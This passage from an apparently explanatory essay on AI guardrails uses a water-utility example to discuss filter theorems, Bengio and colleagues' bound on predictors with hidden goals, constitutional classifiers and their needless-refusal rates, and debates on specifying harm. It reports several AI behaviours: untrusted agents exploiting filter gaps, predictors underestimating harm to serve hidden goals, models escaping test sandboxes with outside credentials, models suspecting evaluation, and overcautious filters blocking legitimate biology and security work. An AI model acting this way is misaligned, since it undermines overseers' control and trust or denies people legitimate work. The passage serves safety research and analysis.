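The theorem is about objectives and doesn't apply directly to filters, because a filter that omits quiet gives the agent no reason to make noise. But an untrusted agent's own goals may well be incomplete. A filter then helps by raising the lowest values the agent can reach. If it blocks any plan that takes quiet below 3, an agent that maximizes only pressure ends with quiet at 3 and pressure at 3.58. The total of 6.58 is within 1% of the best possible. The company doesn't have to decide how much quiet is worth compared with pressure.

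Suppose there is a third attribute, the number of fish in the river, which is in neither the agent's goal nor the filter. The original proof applies again because, as long as the fish are above their minimum, the agent can take more water from the river to raise the pressure without violating the filter. The theorem therefore applies to anything missing from both the goal and the filter, but not to what the filter protects. This supports the earlier conclusion that a filter has to cover harms even if it doesn't weigh them.

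Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a much stronger constraint, in which the agent must leave every attribute outside its objective unchanged. Any gain in the agent's score is then a real gain for people, provided the objective correctly values the attributes it includes. This is an extreme form of the impact limits discussed earlier, and they acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard.

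Their other remedy is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals. They prove that this can guarantee improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If the agent might waste resources, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Similarly, the water company could make its filter cover fish after the first bad season, as long as some fish have survived.

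### A theorem about the predictor's own goals

The search for gaps might also come from the filter itself. If the predictor inside it had developed hidden goals, it might underestimate harm whenever that served them. The central theorem in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

1. The designers choose a harm event, H, and a limit, A_safe, on the total risk the system may add. A predictor is "dangerous" if using it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with always abstaining.
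2. The next step is to sort all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian posterior. Each narrow range of losses is called a loss band.
3. Some share of the predictors in each band is dangerous before training, when their settings are random. R is the largest such share in any band.
4. Training may favour the dangerous predictors within a band. C is the largest factor by which it multiplies their share in any band.
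5. At every step of training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R.

After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C × R. The overall chance is an average across the bands, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

The difficult part is showing that C and R are small, because nobody can calculate either directly. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their mental-health chatbot example, a predictor has to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 replies. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

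They present this figure as an illustration and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure itself depends heavily on independence. If a single misconception, such as a belief that flattery is always harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors, and 1% of predictors had it, R would be at least 1%. They also note in their appendix that dangerous predictors would be much more common if the errors that matter for harm were among those that barely affect the training loss.

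The argument about C is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so nothing steers it towards dangerous ones. Dangerous answers could still share a feature that training favours by accident. The theorem assumes that C is finite, and Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect it to be small but don't prove that it is.

The paper suggests testing the claim about R by searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Readers who doubt the claim about C can still rely on a weaker result, that with enough computing power the predictor approaches the ideal posterior and becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the posterior itself. That result doesn't cover the predictors that training produces along the way. In a press release about the paper, LawZero (2026) calls the argument a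 formal case that rests on assumptions, and says it addresses only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals.

### How good does H have to be?

The guarantee covers only the chosen H. If the water company chooses outages as H, a predictor that consistently underestimates contamination isn't "dangerous" under the theorem, even if many people fall ill.

The company could apply the theorem to several events. With ten events and a limit of one in a million for each, the chance of getting a predictor that is dangerous for at least one of them is at most ten in a million. But the company can't solve the problem by making H as broad as possible, because the argument that R is small applies only to harms that take many coordinated errors. A broad event such as "some resident comes to harm" could take only one bad forecast.

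Bengio and colleagues claim that H need not be perfect. This seems right for the predictor, because its training never rewards it for preventing H. The choice of H does affect training in one way, because the paper requires a minimum share of training to cover questions about harm. That should only make the answers to those questions more accurate.

How much harm an untrusted agent can do depends on the flaw in the filter. Suppose the company meant to set the minimum for quiet at 3 but set it at 2.9. An agent that cares only about pressure will take quiet down to 2.9, and the city's utility will fall from 6.58 to 6.55. If the company leaves quiet out of the filter altogether, and quiet can fall to −10, utility will fall to −5.7. The agent exploits both flaws as far as it can, but the first lets it take quiet only 0.1 below the intended minimum.

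A filter can therefore be slightly wrong about where a harm begins, but it can't safely leave out a whole kind of harm. Even a small error can be dangerous when a harm begins suddenly. If the company sets the minimum for chlorine just below the level that kills bacteria, people may become ill. It can guard against that by setting the minimum well above the level it thinks is necessary.

### How small risks add up

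A filter can also be right about every action and still allow a large total risk. The log-odds rule with a threshold of 0.01 passes any release that raises the log-odds of H by less than 0.01. Suppose H starts with a probability of one in a million, or a log-odds of about −13.8. If 1,000 releases each add just under 0.01, the guardrail passes them all, and the log-odds rise to about −3.8, a probability of about 2%. After 1,500 such releases, the probability is about 77%.

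The rule doesn't detect the increase because it compares releasing an answer with withholding it in the current situation. The risk from earlier releases is present in both cases, so it cancels out.

In practice, the increases in risk may not simply add up. Some releases lower the risk, and two releases that create the same danger may raise it by less than the sum of their separate effects. But if the agent's goals favour H, it will tend to propose releases that raise the risk, so fewer increases will be offset by decreases.

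For this reason, the limit A_safe applies to the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues require that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would stay within this limit, and designers have to check or assume this for each harm event and each system.

To check it, they need to know how the small increases combine. If the increases simply add, the company can divide a total budget among the releases. If A_safe is 1 and there are 1,000 releases, each one may add at most 0.001, and the overall risk rises from one in a million to at most about 2.7 in a million. The system could instead keep a running total and block further increases once the budget is used up. Bengio and colleagues leave the details of such schemes to future work.

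A budget this small requires very precise forecasts. When the risk is one in a million, adding 0.001 to the log-odds raises the risk to 1.001 in a million, a change that few models of a city's water system could detect. The company also has to decide what to do if the budget runs out in November. It could stop the agent's riskier work, including repairs, until January, or allow more risk than it had planned.

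### Training the agent and the filter together

Bengio doesn't expect any filter to withstand an unlimited search. He told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial case "is hopeless", because neural networks always make mistakes and there will always be some way around an imperfect guardrail.

He proposes avoiding that case by controlling how both sides learn. Developers would train the agent and the guardrail together, as a single neural network that predicts both which action to take and how likely an action is to cause harm. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are. Training could then stop the agent from optimising too hard where the guardrail is uncertain, and the guardrail could reject any plan it can't assess reliably.

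Suppose the guardrail rejects any plan it is unsure about, and this catches 99 of every 100 harmful plans it would otherwise have missed. Its error rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, so if an agent tries 100,000 harmful plans, an average of 0.1 will pass instead of 10. The guardrail is confident but wrong about the remaining plans, and a long enough search would still find them. It is therefore necessary to limit the search as well as reject uncertain plans.

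Bengio says the formal guarantee comes from penalising the network in training whenever it departs from the Bayesian predictor, and doesn't depend on these estimates of uncertainty. The guarantee is that the system is extremely unlikely to achieve any harmful goal that would be too hard for a randomly initialised network. He expects similar mathematics to work for the agent, but the 2026 theorem covers only the predictor. According to the paper, training the predictor on feedback from its interactions with the world would fall outside the theorem and bring back the pressure it was meant to remove. An agent trained jointly with its guardrail would need a separate proof.

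Joint training could also be a drawback, because if one network supplies both the agent and the guardrail, they may share a mistaken idea of harm. The guardrail will then pass the plans that the agent is wrong about. At the railway junction, the filter prevented a crash because it was right when the agent was wrong. In the interview, Rob Wiblin suggested that a monitor built very differently would be valuable as an independent judge, even if it were less intelligent, and Bengio agreed. But an independent monitor can't control how the agent searches.

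A more immediate problem is that LawZero's first guardrails are meant for agents that other companies have already trained, so it is too late for joint training. Bengio worries that an agent could find a loophole in a monitor less capable than itself. The companies that build these agents would have to limit how much the agents search for loopholes.

Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top few per cent of plans instead of always taking the best one. Suppose one in a million ordinary plans is both harmful and able to pass the filter. An agent that picks at random from the top 1% will choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 picks, even if all of them rank in the top 1%. An agent that always takes the best plan might choose one every time. The calculation requires knowing how rare such plans are among those the agent considers. The company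 can estimate that for plans its engineers might have written, but not for plans that only a much more capable agent could devise.

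## How well harm has been specified for filters in use

To build the text filters that chatbots already use, AI companies have had to write down what counts as harm. For a few subjects, they have done this well enough to use the filters in paid products.

### From a written policy to a block

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starts with a set of rules in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls these rules a constitution. They list both what the filter should permit and what it should block. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the filter should block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but permit lists of common medications and explanations of high-school chemistry.

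They turn the constitution into a filter in four steps:

1. A language model that developers haven't trained to refuse harmful requests writes questions on all the listed topics, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. The researchers multiply these examples by translating and rewording them, and add a stock of ordinary harmless questions.
3. They train one classifier to judge questions and another to judge answers. As the chatbot writes, the answer classifier keeps estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful.
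4. They choose a threshold, and the system stops any answer whose score exceeds it.

In the guardrail proposals, the threshold C is the risk of harm that people will accept. Sharma and colleagues instead chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in a test set without blocking too many harmless requests. On one set of longer conversations, they let the rate of needless blocks rise by at most half a percentage point. This method required judging how much inconvenience users would put up with, but not what chance of helping to make a chemical weapon is acceptable.

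The researchers call the permitted half of the constitution essential for limiting needless refusals, and they expanded it after an early version refused too often. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available filter, also lists legitimate contexts, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. The filter's developers use these contexts to generate harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. Even a narrow definition of harm therefore requires some knowledge of what people reasonably want to do.

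A traditional classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples, without the policy behind them, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that instead take a written policy as input each time they classify a text. A gaming forum could write its own rule about posts on cheating and apply it without training a model. But OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that uses the written policy. Labelled examples seem to contain information about a rule that its writers didn't manage to put into words.

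### Needless blocks and computing costs

The 2025 constitutional classifiers for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The same methods needlessly blocked about 1.74% of ordinary traffic when used with the constitution from an earlier round of testing, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 0.38 and 1.74 figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a broader policy causes more needless blocks.

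Anthropic has since reduced both the wrongful refusals and the added computing. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that screens every exchange with a check of the model's internal activity, which takes little computing, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. In a month of use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and it adds about 1% to computing costs. The research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a 40-fold saving in computing compared with running a powerful classifier on every exchange.

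Reading a policy afresh each time takes more computing power. OpenAI's in-house tool, Safety Reasoner, works this way, and in some recent launches safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all the computing power. OpenAI also uses small classifiers to first pick out the texts that need a closer look. This amount of computing seems manageable for a chatbot, but a guardrail that had to simulate the physical consequences of each action might need much more.

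### How closely models match human labels

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares several models' judgements with reference labels. In the hardest test, a model judged each text under several policies at once and scored only if it matched the labels for all of them. The larger open model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, and Safety Reasoner on 52.2%.

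That is better than it sounds. If errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right for only 46% of texts.

The larger open model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two older collections of texts. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model caught. If those shares were equal, a score of 82.9% would mean the model missed about one in six harmful texts.

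These scores don't separate a model's mistakes from disagreement among people, and OpenAI's report gives no score for human experts on the same test. If a second expert matched each label 95% of the time, that expert would get everything right across ten policies for about 60% of texts, not far above Safety Reasoner's 52%. With a 99% match rate, the expert would score about 90%, and the model would be far behind. Without a human score, it is hard to know which case is closer to the truth.

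The standard a model is scored against can also be wrong. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's newest models, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notices slightly worse scores on some harmlessness tests. He suspects that the model is often right in these cases and the scoring rubric is wrong. As models improve, it will become harder to tell whether a lower score reflects a worse model or a crude rubric.

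Sharma and colleagues had trouble getting their automatic grading to separate harmless knowledge from information that would really help someone make a weapon. The same words may be harmless or harmful, depending on what the reader already knows and intends to do.

### The same request from different people

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of a biology question for which perhaps 90% of the people asking have a beneficial purpose and 10% have a nefarious one. A model given only the question can't tell the two groups apart, however well it understands harm.

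Anthropic has responded by offering one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable blocks most biology research and risky security tasks such as penetration testing, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

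Suppose the water company hires a security firm to try to break into its pump controllers. The firm's request for help looks much like a criminal's. Suppose also that 10% of members of the public who make such requests intend harm, compared with 0.1% of verified firms, and that helping anyone who intends harm would certainly lead to it. A guardrail with a 3% limit on the probability of harm would block the request from a member of the public and allow it from a verified firm. Both decisions use the same harm event. The requester's identity is part of the context, X, and changes only the probability of that event.

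A rule that depends on who is asking doesn't need a separate definition of harm for each user, but somebody has to decide whom to trust. Anthropic has to judge which applications are beneficial, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the model "could be used both for good and for harm". Access also depends on the tool. Business customers outside the verification programmes can still use Mythos through a product that scans their code for flaws, because that product limits what they can do with the model.

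Users also lose fairly little when Fable's safeguards block a request, because an older Claude model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The loss is probably much larger for a biologist whose main work is blocked.

### How the line moved in five months

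Anthropic chose a conservative filter when it launched the first Fable model in June. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It expected to frustrate legitimate biologists in particular. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic accepted this because misuse of biology could be catastrophic. According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, a newer cybersecurity classifier then flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

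The safeguards have since become less restrictive, for two reasons. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, says that newer biology classifiers flagged 85% fewer harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. That is an improvement in accuracy, since Anthropic had never wanted to block those questions. Anthropic also began to let people use Fable to find flaws in software, though not to write programs that exploit them. This change in the rule contributed to a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity interventions per session.

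With Fable 5.2 in November, cybersecurity blocks fell by another 60% or so and biology blocks by about 40%. If that cybersecurity figure measured the same thing as the earlier one, about 16 blocks would remain for every 100 in the summer. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the previous ones.

Critics of cautious filters predicted that developers would relax them until they became useful, and this is roughly what happened. That doesn't mean Anthropic gave up safety, because designers can start by blocking a whole field and then learn which parts are safe to allow. The line between finding a flaw and exploiting it came from security practice and didn't require a theory of harm, although someone had to decide that the benefits to defenders were worth the risk.

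### Filters that judge actions

Fable's cybersecurity safeguards also apply when it works as an agent, for example in Claude Code, where it edits and runs software. They mainly check whether a task is one of the listed kinds, such as writing an exploit. They therefore intervene on an exploit even if its target is a test machine that nobody uses, but may let through an ordinary software update, which is not a listed kind, even if it would switch off the pumps at a hospital. To catch that update, a filter would need to predict its consequences, as SafePred and DreamGuard attempt to do.

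Filters for actions are also harder to test than filters for text. A person can read an answer about chemistry and label it in a minute. If closing a valve at 2 a.m. causes an outage, testers will know by morning, but damage to an aquifer may take years to appear. Testers who stop after a day will label a plan that ruins the aquifer as safe. They can use a simulator to get results sooner, but they will miss any harm the simulator leaves out.

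Rules about permission avoid much of this difficulty because a violation is visible at once. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. The models could solve most of the more than 1,800 scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, the version from June.

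This test measured the agents, not a filter, but a filter could check for the same event. As in the Medicare case, such a rule works without an estimate of the damage but misses any harm within the agent's permissions. The results may also make the models look better than they are. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

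Anthropic's safeguards also check for patterns of misuse across many requests. A guardrail for the water agent would need similar monitoring to detect that five separate repairs will together leave one district with a single working main.

### Do language models already understand harm?

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made it much easier to specify human values. He was responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had for years emphasised the problem of giving a machine a function that separates valuable outcomes from worthless ones.

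Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI illustrated the problem with a story about a wish. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from the building's centre. A machine that grants exactly this wish might throw her out of the building, because the wish didn't include her being alive and healthy. Yudkowsky concluded that people value many things, which don't reduce to anything simple.

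Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would not make this mistake. It generally did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He also distinguished understanding human values from stating them openly, which matters for guardrails because nobody can use the understanding of a model that lies or stays silent. GPT-4 could give its judgements openly, about as reliably as an average person. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate stand-in for a value function.

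In Barnett's summary of MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky and others had always expected an advanced AI to understand what people want. They thought the hard part was making it care, and that pointing an AI at any chosen goal was about 99% of the problem.

Barnett accepts that GPT-4 may not care about human values, but he thinks this reply misrepresents MIRI's earlier views. In 2016, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". A year later, Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it only to fill a cauldron. Barnett takes such passages as evidence that MIRI thought it was hard both to specify values and to make an AI care about them.

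The reply has much less force against a filter, whoever is right about the history. The model inside a guardrail only has to give the right probability of harm for a plan that would cut off a dialysis clinic, whether or not it cares about the patients.

The model still has to report its judgement honestly, and that judgement has to stay accurate when an agent searches for mistakes in it. The model also has to work out what a plan would do, whereas Barnett's argument concerns outcomes that somebody has already described. Almost anyone can say that a night without water is bad for a hospital, but a plan might contain only the instruction "set valve 12 to 40%". Working out that this would cut off the hospital's water takes knowledge of the pipe network, which a good grasp of ethics doesn't provide.

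Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than an average person's. How accurate a filter must be depends on how many plans it checks and how bad a mistake would be. If an average person misjudges one plan in 100, an equally accurate filter that checks 1,000 plans a day will make ten mistakes a day. If the model is less confident about the plans it gets wrong, the designers can lower the threshold for blocking a plan. The filter will then stop many of the harmful plans it would have approved, but it will also block more harmless ones.

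### Reading the rules as a jury would

Barak wants an AI to show what he calls robust, reasonable compliance with written rules, rather than work out for itself what is best for humanity. He thinks it should follow a rule exactly where the rule is clear, and elsewhere follow its spirit in a way that ordinary people would find reasonable. He compares this to a jury, and says he would rather have an AI simulate typical people than experts in ethics.

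This is a plausible standard for a guardrail's definition of harm. The water company could forbid the agent to leave homes without usable water, and its guardrail could check whether a jury of residents would count a morning of brown water as a violation. Most juries would probably say no, so the guardrail could ignore the distress reading that blocked the flushing plan earlier. A jury is less useful for technical questions. Residents can say whether contaminated water is a harm, but not whether a given drop in pressure will cause contamination. The company needs engineers to judge that, just as OpenAI relied on experts to judge how its policies apply.

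Barak acknowledges that his approach rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. It also rules out an AI version of John Brown, the American abolitionist whose views on slavery were in the minority in his time. Barak accepts this because he wants people to write the rules and decide when to break them. He also says that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems follow rules this reliably.

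A guardrail can avoid part of this problem because it only blocks actions. Its designers could let it stop a plan that the rules permit but a jury would find appalling, and refer the plan to a person. Stopping the plan would only cause a delay, which is usually less dangerous than the drastic things an agent might do if it broke its rules for moral reasons. The exception is when the plan is an urgent repair.

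Barak also thinks detecting misuse matters more than refusing requests. He quotes a colleague who said an alarm protects a house better than a lock. If a flag only starts an investigation, the threshold can be lower, because a false alarm doesn't affect the user. The water company could let the agent make an unusual valve change and have an engineer check it within the hour. That works if the engineer can undo the change by reopening the valve, but not if salt has already entered an aquifer.

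### From a few subjects to everything an agent does

Anthropic's classifiers are good evidence against the strongest version of the claim that a filter needs the right utility function. Their designers listed some subjects to block and some to allow, without having to rank all possible outcomes, and the system now refuses only one harmless request in 2,000.

That success is partly due to the subject, however, because international law already lists the most dangerous chemicals. Anthropic uses the list in its own example of the rule, in which Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making "Schedule 1" chemicals. The water company can similarly borrow drinking-water standards, but there is no comparable standard for how much disruption a repair is worth.

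The low rate of needless blocks also depends on how rarely people ask about chemical weapons or anything close to them. If 1% of conversations come close to a forbidden subject, and the filter needlessly blocks 5% of those, the overall rate is 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues found that needless refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. But the water agent moves water that people depend on, so every action it takes is close to a possible harm. At 1,000 actions a day, a rate of 0.05% would mean one needless block every two days, while 5% would mean 50 a day.

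A general-purpose agent would also need many more policies. If 100 policies each independently blocked 0.05% of harmless actions, the filter would block about 5% of them. If each policy blocked 0.38%, the 2025 rate, the filter would block about 32%. Better classifiers can reduce these figures, so the number of subjects alone doesn't make the task impossible.

A chatbot's filter can usually avoid trade-offs like the one between an outage and contamination, because refusing to explain how to purify a nerve agent doesn't put anyone in danger. Fable's designers still faced a mild form of this problem in deciding whether to allow searches for software flaws, which help both defenders and attackers. They could start by blocking the searches and letting an older model answer while they worked out a better rule. A water company may not have that much time if a pumping station needs repair tonight.
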